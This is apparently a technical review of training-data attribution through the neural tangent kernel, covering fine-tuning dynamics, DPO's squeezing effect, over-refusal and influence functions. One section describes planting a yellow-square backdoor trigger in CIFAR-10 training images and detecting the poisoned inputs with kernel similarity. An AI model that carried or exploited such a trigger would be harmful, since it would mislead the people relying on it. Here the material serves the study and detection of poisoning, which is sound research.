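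So an image's difficulty isn't fixed. But this experiment doesn't use the kernel, and shrinking a training set also changes other things, such as the number of updates per epoch and how noisy the measurement is. A second experiment is more informative because it uses lpNTK to choose which images to add to the training set. Guo and colleagues clustered the images by lpNTK and took the central image of each class's largest cluster as a target. They then added equal numbers of images that were highly, moderately or least interchangeable with the targets. Over 100 random seeds, the networks learned the targets fastest with the most interchangeable additions and slowest with the least interchangeable ones. The kernel also captured more than colour. For a red car seen from behind, it ranked a yellow car seen from the front above two other red cars.

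Forgetting offers a direct test of one-step prediction. A network forgets an image if it classifies the image correctly before an update and wrongly after it. Guo and colleagues used a small learning rate, 0.001, and predicted from the kernel which images in one batch the network would forget when it trained on the next:

| Data | Forgetting events | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
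| MNIST | 7,873 | 42.7% | 59.0% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,799 | 49.5% | 69.5% | 57.8% |

Precision is the share of predicted forgetting events that happened, recall is the share of actual events that the method predicted, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The experiment checked 128 images per update over ten seeds, for 50 updates on MNIST and 700 on CIFAR-10, and the network forgot an image in roughly 12% of checks on MNIST and 0.3% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would have had a precision close to those rates. More than half of the events the method predicted never happened, but it still does far better than random guessing, even though it reduces each kernel block to one number and assumes uniform predictions.

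In the last experiments, Guo and colleagues removed redundant training examples. They counted an example as redundant if its lpNTK with some other example was larger than its lpNTK with itself. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.17% without the redundant images and 93.28% with the full set, a difference that was not statistically significant. Applying the same rule with the unlabelled pseudo-NTK reduced accuracy to 90.93%. This supports the use of labels, although the two reduced sets may differ in size because the rule does not fix how many images to remove.

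They then removed a random 10% of the largest cluster as well, bringing the total removed to about 20%, and accuracy rose slightly to 93.55%. Pruning with four other scores gave accuracies between 92.53% and 93.32%. The advice reverses when data is scarce. Networks trained on only 1% or 5% of MNIST did better when all the images came from the largest cluster than when they were sampled at random. Whether an example is worth keeping therefore depends on how many others remain, which no fixed pairwise score can reflect.

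Guo and colleagues list several limits. They choose the number of clusters and the share of data to remove by rules of thumb. Computation grows with the square of the number of examples. lpNTK also needs the parameters of a network that already performs well, so it cannot yet guide the training run it describes. Guo and colleagues applied lpNTK only between training examples, and none of their experiments compares an individual score with the effect of retraining without the corresponding example. The experiments therefore support lpNTK as a measure of interaction more than as an attribution score.

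### Fine-tuning language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the one-step formula to language models, where both the training example and the query are sequences of tokens. Let p_m be the model's probabilities for token m of the query's answer. A step on a training answer with L tokens changes their logarithms by

Δ log p_m ≈ η A_m Σ_l K_{m,l} (e_l − p_l)

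where the sum runs over the L tokens, e_l marks the correct token at position l, and K_{m,l} is the kernel block for the two positions. The three factors are those of the classifier formula, except that the softmax factor is now A_m = I − **1** p_m^T, because the formula tracks log-probabilities, which makes changes in unlikely answers easier to see.

The kernel now depends on the answers as well as the prompts, so we can study how learning one answer to a question changes the probability of a different answer. To extend the analysis beyond one step, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of an example on other examples stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than a constant kernel.

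Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of many answers that the models had not trained on for those prompts. Paraphrases of the preferred answer became more likely at first and then less likely. According to Ren and Sutherland, kernel similarity to the preferred answer makes the paraphrases more likely while the errors are large. They say this effect weakens as the errors shrink, and the paraphrases then become less likely because all probabilities must sum to one. Scrambled versions of the preferred answer, which should have little kernel similarity to it, became less likely from the start.

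The probability of the correct answer to a different training question kept rising, even though that answer was wrong for the question at hand. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how fine-tuning encourages a certain kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. The curves fit this explanation well. However, in these tests they used the kind of text to judge which answers had high kernel values, so the curves support the general account but don't test its numbers.

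### The squeezing effect

Preference training also teaches models to avoid certain answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the model is trained to raise the probability of the first relative to the second. The update contains one term that pushes the preferred answer's probability up and another that pushes the rejected answer's probability down. Both terms shrink as the model learns to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.

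Long DPO runs often make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely. A softmax over four answers shows where the probability goes. If the four logits are the parameters, the kernel is the identity matrix. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 to lower the log-probability of a single answer then reduces that answer's logit by one minus its probability, and raises each other answer's logit by that answer's own probability.

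| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.10. More than nine tenths of that gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. To first order, when one answer is pushed down, another gains only if its probability exceeds Σp² − p_r, where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities and p_r is the probability of the answer pushed down. When D is pushed down, the threshold is 0.538 − 0.01 = 0.528, and only A exceeds it. When A is pushed down, the threshold is negative, so all the other answers gain.

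Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression that the probability of the rejected answer falls and that of the most likely other answer rises. The remaining answers also tend to become less likely, especially when the distribution is sharply peaked and the rejected answer is very unlikely. DPO often uses answers written by people or other models, which tend to be unlikely under the model in training. This would help explain why DPO usually works better with answers sampled from the model itself.

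In their DPO runs, nearly every answer they tracked became less likely. The exception was the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. During ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred answers had risen only from −130 to −90. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that process images and text, and traces it to rejected answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. DPO's built-in weighting often fails to reduce the gradients from these answers enough.

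Ren and Sutherland tried a counter-intuitive remedy. They first fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO started. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with the standard recipe, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. The probabilities of the other answers also fell more slowly, as the theory predicts.

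This is good evidence for the squeezing effect, but weaker evidence for the kernel's role. The toy example has an identity kernel and still shows squeezing, because the softmax alone produces it. Relying only on similarity can therefore mislead attribution. An answer may become more likely because the model trained *against* a quite different answer, and a search for similar training texts would not find that cause.

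### Reinforcement learning and over-refusal

Later work uses the formula to explain side effects of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. One such effect is that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the kernel into two parts, the inner product of two texts' final-layer features and a part that contains the gradients of those features. If the inner product is never negative, the first part makes a step that rewards a sampled token raise that token more than any other, whatever the context. The model would then grow more confident in what it already tends to write.

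Tomihari measured an average cosine between the features of different texts of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with no negative values. During reinforcement learning on the Pythia model, the entropy of the first token (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) fell steadily, and so did the diversity of the answers. The causal link between the high cosines and these declines is inferred from the formula rather than measured, and the inference covers only samples with a positive reward. The experiment's algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt and gives below-average answers a negative weight, which reverses the effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also extends the framework to GRPO, with a score for each token that is meant to identify harmful tokens before the update.

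Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, taught a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to solve jigsaw puzzles and then tested its older skills. The original model scored 88.8 on a benchmark for locating objects from descriptions. It scored 6.1 after 200 steps of supervised training on bare puzzle solutions, but 88.4 after 27,360 steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised training on correct answers collected during the reinforcement learning left the score at 84.6, so most of the difference came from the data, not the algorithm.

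The kernel explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues found much larger kernel norms between the old skills and the bare solutions than between the old skills and solutions with written-out reasoning. But the norms don't explain why reasoning written by GPT-4o caused more forgetting (a score of 74.2) than the model's own. Zhang and colleagues argue that if learning text A changes the likelihood of text B, then learning B changes the likelihood of A equally, so text that the base model already finds fairly likely should do less harm. This symmetry doesn't determine whether the likelihoods rise or fall, though, since two texts can also harm each other equally.

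The same distinction between measurement and argument applies to over-refusal, where a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones such as "How to kill a python process". In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. All three then refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked harmful. They computed kernel norms for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless-looking prompts and 25 that only looked harmful, using just the first token of the answer and the most likely choices for it. The norms between harmful prompts and those that only looked harmful were high throughout training.

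Lu and colleagues conclude from this that refusal spreads in proportion to the kernel. But a norm has no sign, so a large norm shows that two prompts interact strongly, not whether refusing one makes refusing the other more or less likely. Guo and colleagues rejected norms because they lack a sign.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. Before the safety training, they added a short stage that pushes apart the model's internal features for the two kinds of prompt, and the kernel norm between them fell substantially. On OR-Bench, a set of suspicious-looking prompts not used in the added stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% with the stage and 34% without it. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed (94% with the stage, 95% without). Quality fell, as the model won only 45.8% of comparisons with the version that skipped the stage.

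Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating the features must reduce the kernel norm, but one step is invalid. It assumes that the product of two vectors' lengths is at most their inner product, whereas the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the inner product is at most the product of the lengths. The measured fall in the norm is therefore the only evidence linking the features to the kernel. Because the added stage changed both the features and the kernel, the experiment can't show which change reduced the refusals.

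## Second view: rewrite the trained network as a weighted sum over its training examples

The one-step formula splits the change in a prediction into one term per training example. A training run is a long series of such steps, so adding up the terms should account for the whole prediction. Suppose the total has the form

f(x_q) = b + Σ_i a_i K(x_q, x_i)

where the weights a_i and the constant b are the same for every query. A model of this form is a kernel machine. It compares the query with every training example and adds up the weighted similarities, so a_i K(x_q, x_i) is the contribution of example i. If a trained network is equivalent to a kernel machine, its predictions have a complete explanation in terms of its data. The contributions cover the entire run, sum to the output with nothing left over, and don't require a label for the query.

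### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derives such a sum from gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero. For a network with one output, the prediction at the query then changes at the rate

df(x_q)/dt = −Σ_i K_t(x_q, x_i) g_i(t)

where K_t is the eNTK at time t. This is the one-step formula for an infinitely small step. Integrating it over the whole run gives

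f_T(x_q) = f_0(x_q) − Σ_i ∫ K_t(x_q, x_i) g_i(t) dt

This is exact for gradient flow, even if the network is narrow and its kernel changes. To make it look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the integral of the kernel:

K_path(x_q, x_i) = ∫ K_t(x_q, x_i) dt

a_i = −∫ K_t(x_q, x_i) g_i(t) dt / K_path(x_q, x_i)

K_path is the path kernel. The weight a_i is the average of −g_i over the training run, weighted by the kernel at each moment, and b is the initial network's output.

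The objection is that a_i depends on the query, because the query appears in the average. Suppose the error on a training example is 1 during the first half of training and 0.2 during the second. The example's weight is then 1 for a query that resembles it only in the first half, and 0.2 for a query that resembles it only in the second. Domingos acknowledges that both a_i and b depend on the query, but argues that the a_i still play a similar role to the example weights in an ordinary kernel machine.

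Almost any function fits the formula once the weights can vary with the query. For each query x_q, it is enough to give one training example x_i with a non-zero kernel value the weight (f(x_q) − b)/K(x_q, x_i) and all the others a weight of zero. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) says it is under discussion whether such models form a more general class than kernel machines.

Attribution is still possible despite this objection, because the integral for each example is well defined without being split into a weight and a similarity. It adds up all of the example's effects on the prediction during training. The objection is a more serious problem for Domingos's broader conclusion that deep networks rely on predefined features rather than discovering new representations. The path kernel depends on the parameters at every moment of training, which depend on the data, so it already contains whatever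 the network learned.

The initial output can also be a large part of the prediction. At x = 2, the toy network trained to convergence outputs 6, of which 4 is the initial output. For a fine-tuned language model, the initial output is the pretrained model's output.

### Exact sums for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, so the path kernel is only approximate. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes this error. Within each step, it keeps the training gradients fixed, because gradient descent computes them only at the start, and it averages the query's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The inner product of the training gradients and this average gives the exact change in the prediction.

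The toy network's first step confirms this. The parameters (a, b) move from (1, 2) to (1.2, 2.1). At x = 2 the gradient is (2b, 2a), which averages (4.1, 2.2) along the line between them, and the training gradient at the start is (2, 1). The inner product of these two vectors is 10.4. Multiplying it by the learning rate of 0.1 and the error of 1 gives 1.04, which is the true rise in the prediction. The ordinary kernel gave 1.00.

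This comparison isn't a kernel because it isn't symmetric. Bell and colleagues therefore tag each input as training or query and use a different feature map for each tag. This makes the comparison symmetric, but the same image can now have two feature vectors. They also set the final layer's initial weights to zero, so that b is the same for every query. Each training step is then a kernel machine whose weights don't depend on the query, and the trained network is the sum of these machines.

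Merging them into one requires the derivative of the loss to stay constant during training. For classifiers, Bell and colleagues achieve this by counting the log-softmax as part of the network. The outputs are then log-probabilities, the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, and its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. But this moves the error into the kernel, because the gradient of the log-probability is J_i^T (e_i − p(x_i)), which contains the error and shrinks as the network fits the example. The theorem still holds, but all examples now have the same weight, and the kernel mixes similarity with how badly the network fitted each example during training, so importance and similarity are no longer separate.

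The averaging matters in practice. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, evaluating the query's gradient once per step, as in earlier path kernels, gave predictions that matched the network's poorly, while 200 evaluations per step gave a close match. The method also needs the parameters at every step and the gradient of every training example at those parameters. With 200 evaluations per step, a run of 10,000 steps would take two million gradients for each output of a single query.

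Even an exact sum doesn't determine a unique set of contributions. Bell and colleagues note that the straight line is just one of the valid paths between two parameter settings, and that changing the parameters one at a time gives the same output. However, the choice of path can change how much each example contributes. Suppose the query's output is the product of two parameters, both equal to 1, and one step raises both to 2, the first because of example A and the second because of example B. The output rises by 3. Along the straight line, each example contributes 1.5, but if the first parameter moves before the second, A contributes 1 and B contributes 2. The ambiguity is of order η² per step, so it shrinks with the learning rate.

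### Representer methods

The path kernel needs the whole training history. Representer points, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2018, need only the finished network. They treat every layer except the last as a fixed function φ that turns an input into a feature vector, so that f(x) = w · φ(x). Suppose w minimises the average loss over N examples plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

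w = Σ_i a_i φ(x_i), with a_i = −g_i/(Nλ)

The prediction is therefore exactly Σ_i a_i φ(x_i) · φ(x_q), with weights a_i that don't depend on the query. If the last layer is not at such a minimum, one has to refit it first. The larger drawback is that the sum explains only the last layer, so it cannot show which training examples shaped the features that the earlier layers compute.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, extend this to any score of the form a_i K(x_i, x_q). They prove that only scores of this form satisfy a set of five axioms. One axiom requires that an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other, and another requires that the product of the scores around any loop of examples is the same in both directions. Using such scores means assuming these axioms, but the theorem isn't evidence that networks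 satisfy them. The exact sum for gradient flow generally breaks the loop axiom, because the kernel changes while the errors shrink.

Their experiments are more informative about where the weights should come from. They trained small convolutional networks on two-class versions of four datasets. For each test input, they removed up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples that had the most negative scores, then measured how much the prediction score rose after retraining. The kernel in this comparison was always the eNTK of the finished network:

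| Source of the weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity (text) | AGNews (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted to imitate the network | 1.88 | 2.27 | – | – |
| Loss derivatives after training | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Loss derivatives summed over training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Refitting took too much computation to use on the text models. On images it did worse than both alternatives, while the sums recorded during training did best in every comparison. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss derivatives become less informative once the loss flattens out. This makes sense because an example that contributed a lot to early training may have almost no error at the end.

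The choice of kernel also matters. With recorded weights, last-layer features scored well below the eNTK on CIFAR-10 (2.26) and Toxicity (1.34), but almost the same as it on MNIST (3.44).

### A surrogate fitted after training

Engel and colleagues also start from the finished network. They compute the normalised trace-NTK once, then use the original labels to fit a weight W_ci for every class c and training example i, by minimising cross-entropy. The score of example i for class c is

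A_ci = W_ci K(x_q, x_i) + b_c/N

where b_c/N is an equal share of the fitted bias, so that the scores add up to the surrogate's logit. The kernel comes from one moment in training and the weights from a separate fit, so no theorem makes this surrogate equal to the network. The case for it depends on how well the two agree. Engel and colleagues compared their probabilities for the correct class across test inputs:

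| Network and data | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (points) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (2 classes) | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional, MNIST (2 classes) | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 (2 classes) | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (2 classes) | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | −0.28 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | 0.700 |
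| BERT-base, CoLA | −0.1 | 0.78 |

A tau of 0.776 means the surrogate and the network order about 89% of pairs of test images the same way. With last-layer features, the tau on ResNet18 falls to 0.630, or about 82% of pairs. This drop can't be seen from accuracy alone, because the surrogate's accuracy is still within 0.2 points of the network's.

The tau of 0.776 is hard to judge without a baseline. Engel and colleagues calculate that two unrelated two-class models would reach a tau of about 0.5 if both were nearly always right, because they would order almost every pair of images from different classes the same way. Using the probability of the correct class should largely remove this effect, but any two good models probably do well on the same images, which would also raise tau. The natural control would be the tau between two ResNet18s trained from different seeds.

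The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of kernels. On BERT, the trace-NTK has a tau of 0.81 and last-layer features have 0.52. But the trace-NTK surrogate and the network made the same mistake on 67% of the sentences that at least one of them misclassified, compared with 91% for the surrogate that uses last-layer features.

When Engel and colleagues fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the true labels, the trace-NTK's tau on ResNet18 dropped from 0.776 to 0.442. This is surprising, because fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs should make it imitate the network better. They speculate that the surrogate and the network solve the same optimisation problem when both are fitted to the true labels. If so, part of the agreement between them may come from solving the same task, rather than from the surrogate capturing how this particular network solves it.

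### Matching outputs without matching reasons

Even if the surrogate matches the network on every input, the contributions of the training examples may not be uniquely determined. Tsai and colleagues prove that when the kernel matrix is singular, different weights can produce the same surrogate. For example, if the training set contains two copies of an image, giving them weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 100 and −98 leads to the same predictions but very different scores for each copy. Regularisation selects one of these solutions, but that choice comes from the fitting procedure, not the network.

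The agreement is also weaker outside ordinary test data. Engel and colleagues trained support vector machines, a type of kernel machine, on the kernels of small networks that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. The kernel machines were much more vulnerable than the networks to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause an error. Engel and colleagues accept that a surrogate isn't guaranteed to reach its answers in the same way as the network.

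The refitted weights also can't be used to predict what the network would do if it were trained without a given example, because retraining would change the network's features and therefore the kernel, which the surrogate holds fixed. Deleting the example's term from the sum doesn't even give the leave-one-out effect for the surrogate, because refitting without the example would change the other weights too. This is most obvious when a duplicate of the example remains in the training set.

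A surrogate can directly model the effect of removing training data if it is fitted to the results of training on different subsets. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, apply this approach to whole training tasks. Their kernel compares subsets of tasks instead of inputs, so the surrogate can represent interactions between tasks. Its correlation with leave-one-out results was 25% higher than that of additive methods. To avoid retraining on every subset, they estimate the results from gradients, with average errors between 0.4% and 2.4% in four settings.

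### Poisoned images

The most striking result in favour of Engel and colleagues' kernels comes from a network with a planted backdoor. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as deer. The trained network then classified nearly every test image with a yellow square as a deer. To detect test images with the square, they used each kernel to find the five training images most similar to a given test image, and flagged the test image if three of the five were poisoned.

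| Kernel | Precision | Recall | Tau, clean images | Tau, poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-NTK | 99.99% | 100% | 0.643 | 0.569 |
| Trace-NTK, unnormalised | 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.344 | 0.125 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 99.99% | 100% | 0.554 | 0.665 |
| Features from many layers | 99.71% | 100% | 0.430 | 0.261 |
| Last-layer features | 1.65% | 50.61% | 0.552 | 0.454 |

Detection is almost perfect for four of the five kernels, but it uses only the similarities K, not the fitted weights W. It can therefore succeed even when the surrogate is poor. The unnormalised kernel finds nearly every poisoned image, although its surrogate has a tau of just 0.125 on them. The experiment is good evidence that the kernels can find training images with the same trigger, but no evidence that the contributions are right. It is also an easy test, because every poisoned image contains the same conspicuous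 square.

The precision and recall reported for last-layer features can't both be correct. The clean and poisoned test sets are the same size, so a recall of 50.61% would imply a precision of at least 33%. Perhaps they are transposed. Either way, these features fail, probably because the last layer represents a poisoned image much like any other deer.

The trace-NTK's tau of 0.569 on poisoned images may understate how closely its surrogate agrees with the network. The surrogate's accuracy on these images is within 0.1 points of the network's, so it reproduces the backdoor. But if the network is almost certain that every image is a deer, tau mostly compares how the two models rank the images by tiny differences in confidence.

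### Is attribution concentrated or spread out?

Attribution tools usually display only the few training examples with the highest scores, which Engel and colleagues found can mislead. For every CIFAR-10 test image they plotted, the mean contribution of each class's training images to the predicted logit lay within the middle half of that class's contributions, so a few outliers were not responsible for the mean. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if a class's contributions are all positive and the top five are each ten times the average, those five account for only 1% of the class's total.

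Negative contributions make a short list even less informative. In one example, the network misclassified an inflatable boat as a frog, and a display of the most similar images would not explain why. In the surrogate, cat images made the largest positive contributions, to the cat logit, but images of other classes lowered that logit enough that the frog logit was highest.

Engel and colleagues attribute the spread to cosine normalisation, because unnormalised kernels gave a much narrower interquartile range. The algebra suggests a less direct role. Write n(x) for √K(x, x), where K is the unnormalised trace-NTK. The kernel part of a contribution is then

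W_ci K_cos(x_q, x_i) = (W_ci / n(x_i)) K(x_q, x_i) / n(x_q)

Dividing by n(x_q) scales every contribution to a query equally, and dividing by n(x_i) is the same as changing that example's weight. An unnormalised surrogate could therefore give each example the same share of every query as a normalised one does. In the toy network, giving a training example at x = 1 ten times the weight of one at x = 10 makes their contributions equal without normalisation. Normalisation affects the spread only through the weights that the fitting procedure finds.

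The narrower range is also weak evidence of concentration. A narrow box would mean that a handful of images dominate only if there were also a few extreme outliers; otherwise, the contributions would be even more uniform. The unnormalised surrogate also describes the network less well, with a tau of 0.658 on ResNet18 against 0.776, so even a concentrated result from it would be a poor guide to the network.

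The exact path kernel provides a check that uses neither cosine normalisation nor refitted weights. On a synthetic three-class problem, Bell and colleagues found that points near the decision boundary contributed slightly more than others in their class, because the network kept getting them wrong late in training. They concluded that most contributions to a prediction reflect a general change in the network's internal representation, built from a wide range of the data. The network was small and they judged the pattern from plots, but the result suggests that attribution can be spread across many training examples even without normalisation.

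## Third view: predict the effect of retraining without an example

Kernel-machine contributions divide up a prediction that a network has already made. Many practical questions are instead about what a model would predict after retraining, for example if a photographer withdraws her pictures from the training set or a curator deletes a batch of doubtful labels. A third approach to attribution therefore defines an example's influence as its leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a prediction when the model is retrained without that example.

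The best argument for this definition is that it gives attribution a correct answer, which an experimenter can check by retraining. It also accounts for the rest of the data. For instance, when the toy network trained on two copies of an example, each copy had a leave-one-out effect of zero. One-step effects and sums over the training path can't detect this redundancy because they describe only the actual training run.

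### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate, without refitting a model, how removing a data point would affect it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning.

Suppose training minimises a total loss L, the sum of the examples' losses ℓ_j plus any penalty on the parameters. At the minimum, the gradient of L is zero. Now multiply the loss of example i by 1 + ε. The minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), where

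∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ_i(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H dθ/dε + ∇ℓ_i = 0, so dθ/dε = −H^(−1) ∇ℓ_i

Here H is the Hessian, the P × P matrix of second derivatives of L. Setting ε = −1 removes the example. If we extend the slope at ε = 0 all the way to −1, removal moves the parameters by H^(−1) ∇ℓ_i, and the estimated leave-one-out effect on the query is

influence = −∇f(x_q)^T H^(−1) ∇ℓ_i

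The one-step formula is the same, except that it has the learning rate η in place of H^(−1).

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. If an example pulls the parameters in a direction where the total loss rises steeply, the other examples limit how far they move, and dividing by the large curvature makes the influence small. In a flat direction, the same pull moves the parameters much further.

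To see whether this matters, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influences on a test image of a 7. Pixel values are never negative, so without H^(−1) every training 7 counts as helpful and every training 1 as harmful. Under the full formula, many of the training 7s were harmful. Leaving out the training error instead exaggerated the influence of images the model already fitted.

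For a large network, H is impractical to build. For ResNet18, it would have about 120 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by solving H s = ∇f(x_q) for the vector s with an iterative method, which needs only products of H with vectors. Computing such a product on a single example takes about as long as computing a gradient. The dot product of s with each training example's gradient then gives that example's score for the query.

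Koh and Liang retrained a logistic regression on ten-class MNIST, leaving out each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and the measured changes closely matched the predicted ones. They also report agreement for a convolutional network, but they retrained it by continuing from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps, which probably kept each retrained network close to the original. The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and training that has reached its minimum. Deep networks rarely meet these conditions, and it is unclear what the formula estimates when they don't.

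### Leverage

Even when every assumption holds, removing an example is not an infinitesimal change. Take a model with one parameter, f(x) = wx, and two training examples: x = 1 with target 1, and x = 2 with target 4. With half the squared error as the loss and a penalty of w²/2 (a method called ridge regression), the total loss is

(w − 1)²/2 + (2w − 4)²/2 + w²/2

Its derivative is 6w − 9, so the fitted weight is 1.5. Without the second example, the derivative is 2w − 1 and the weight is 0.5, so removing that example changes the weight by −1.

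The influence function gives a much smaller change. The Hessian is 6 and the second example's gradient is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, so the estimate is −2/6 = −1/3. This is too small in magnitude because the Hessian includes a curvature of 4 from the removed example. Dividing by the curvature of the remaining data instead gives −2/2 = −1, which is exact.

A quantity called leverage makes the same correction without a second Hessian. For squared loss and a single output, the leverage of example i is

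h_i = J_i H^(−1) J_i^T

This is how far the model's output at x_i rises when the target y_i rises by 1. Dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h_i gives the exact effect for any linear model with squared loss:

| Removed example | Estimated change in w | Leverage | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | +0.083 | 1/6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| x = 2 | −0.333 | 2/3 | −1 | −1 |

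Without the correction, the scores are too small and out of proportion. The second example's true effect is ten times the first's, but the uncorrected estimates differ by a factor of four.

### Solving over examples instead of parameters

The eNTK enters when the model is linearised. The Hessian for squared loss with a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖² is then J^T J + λI, where J stacks the Jacobians of all the training examples. A standard matrix identity turns the inverse over parameters into an inverse over examples:

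J_q (J^T J + λI)^(−1) J_i^T = K(x_q, X) (K + λI)^(−1) e_i

K is the kernel matrix of the training set, and e_i picks out column i. For one output, the influence of example i is therefore

K(x_q, X) (K + λI)^(−1) e_i (y_i − f(x_i))

and its leverage is 1 − λ[(K + λI)^(−1)]_ii. The one-step formula multiplies the training error by K(x_q, x_i) alone. The inverse matrix corrects that similarity for the overlap between example i and the rest of the training set.

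Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, extend this form to any loss that is convex in the outputs, and to the deletion of whole groups. Retraining a linearised model moves its parameters only along the training examples' gradients, so one coefficient per example and output describes the entire change. Call the trained model's coefficients α, so that its output is f_0(x) + K(x, X) α. Deleting the examples d sets their coefficients to zero, and those of the retained examples r change by the solution of

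(W K_rr + λI) Δα_r = W K_rd α_d

where W contains the second derivatives of the retained losses with respect to the outputs. The query's output then changes by

Δf(x_q) ≈ K(x_q, X_r) Δα_r − K(x_q, X_d) α_d

These equations keep the penalty fixed, as in the ridge example. Sun and Valaee assign a share of the penalty to each example, which adds a term. In the ridge example, the coefficients are −0.5 and 1, and W is 1. Deleting the second example gives 2Δα = 2, so Δα = 1, and the output at x = 1 changes by 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which is the correct change.

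The system has one row for each output of each retained example, regardless of the network's size, and it shrinks as more examples are deleted. However, this approach requires computing and storing the kernel matrix, which in one experiment had 400 million entries for only 2,000 MNIST digits with ten classes.

Sun and Valaee tested the method on linearised networks, deleting between 10% and 90% of the data. It was generally faster than solving over parameters, and its results were about as close to the retrained model as those from solving over parameters. The timings exclude computing the kernel matrix, which may be the slowest step. With half the data deleted, the method also gave accurate estimates for infinitely wide networks, which a method that works with parameters can't handle.

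The theory requires a positive penalty, training to convergence, and a Jacobian whose rows are linearly independent. Exact duplicates and the ridge example both violate the last condition, although the equations above still give the right answer for the ridge example because λ keeps the system solvable. The real network must also behave like its linearisation, which is harder to satisfy. Sun and Valaee achieved this with a strong penalty on moving away from the initial parameters. Strengthening the penalty made the estimates match retraining more closely, but the network did worse on test images. Their experiments also deleted large groups of examples, so the results support using the method to remove data more than to score single examples.

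### Networks that fit every example

An influence score contains the training error, which is often close to zero in large networks. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) examines this problem. For a wide network with squared loss, the usual estimate contains the network's error on the example after training on it, whereas the true effect contains the error the network would make if it had never trained on the example. The first error equals the second multiplied by 1 − h_i.

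Zhang and Zhang prove that, apart from a small second-order term, the estimate misses at least a fraction λ_min/(λ_min + λ) of the true effect, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix and λ is the penalty. If λ_min is 1, the estimate misses at least half of the effect with a penalty of 1, and at least 99% with a penalty of 0.01.

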